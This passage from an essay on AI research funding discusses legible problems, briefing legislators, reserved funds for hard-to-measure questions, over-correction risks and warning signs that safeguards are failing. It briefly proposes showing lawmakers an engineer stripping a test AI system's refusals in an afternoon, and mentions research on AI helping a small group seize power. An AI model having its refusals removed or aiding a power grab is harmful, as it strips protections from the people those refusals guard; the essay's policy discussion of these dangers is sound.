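Evidence will not influence decision-makers who don't understand the problem. Wei Dai's argument about legible problems implies that explaining a danger can be almost as valuable as solving it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting between two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts on security and AI. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and global stability, although they knew that the timing was uncertain and that people disagree about what "AGI" means. The meeting suggests that politicians will discuss a danger before anyone can measure it, but much more than agreement at a meeting is needed to change policy.

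A demonstration may be more persuasive than a discussion. In the defence ministry example, a researcher could let members of Parliament watch an engineer remove a test system's refusals in an afternoon. She could then ask them to explain the problem in their own words and say what would convince them that the ministry had fixed it. The main drawbacks are the time this takes and the risk that a vivid demonstration makes an unlikely danger seem likely.

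### Over-correction

A field can overcorrect for streetlight bias, since a fund reserved for hard-to-measure questions will attract people who write confidently about things nobody can check. Applicants should therefore have to say what kind of conclusion they expect to reach and what would show that it was wrong. The funder could also pay a critic to look for flaws in each finished report, and publish the critique alongside it.

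Neglected subjects may also become prestigious for being neglected, and applicants can easily make a subject look neglected by defining it narrowly. For example, a few dozen people study how AI could help a small group seize power, and perhaps nobody studies this in small island states, but that doesn't make the islands the best topic. Before reviewers give an applicant credit for choosing a neglected subject, they should ask how much of the existing research on related subjects would apply to it.

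Funding distant questions could also take money from work on harms people already suffer, as AlgorithmWatch fears. Funders can reduce this risk by taking the money from repeated studies of the same usage logs instead of from work on discrimination or unsafe products. Some visible problems, such as AI's environmental harm, are neglected too, so fair auditors might recommend more work on them.

The right size for a reserved fund depends on estimates that could easily be wrong. In the earlier comparison, a year's work was worth 1.0 units on the harder question and 0.6 on the measurable one. This assumed a 10 per cent chance of success each year on the harder question, if research could answer it at all. If the true chance is 5 per cent, a year's work on the harder question is worth only 0.5 units, and the measurable question is the better choice. Funders should therefore start with a modest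 fund and enlarge it if the work turns out well.

### Signs that a safeguard is failing

Funders should decide what failure would look like before they begin, because they may later be reluctant to admit it.

| Safeguard | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Starting from decisions | Applicants add a decision to the proposal after choosing the dataset |
| Coverage audits | The same gaps appear for three years, with no explanation and no new grants |
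| Reserved funds | Most of the money goes to projects that already had data, or nobody ever reports a failure |
| Scenarios and games | Every session ends with recommendations that the designers already favoured |
| Disclosure rules | Officials receive many reports but can't name anything they learned from them |
| Explaining obscure problems | Politicians repeat the phrase but can't say what would count as a solution |
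| Checks on over-correction | Critics never change a conclusion, or studies of present harms lose their funding |

A lack of results is harder to interpret. If a fund supports 20 independent projects that each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 12 per cent chance that all of them will fail, so the funder shouldn't close the fund after one such round. The chance of two such rounds in a row is only about 1.5 per cent. After a second, she should suspect that the projects are less promising than she thought, or that her reviewers can't recognise a success.
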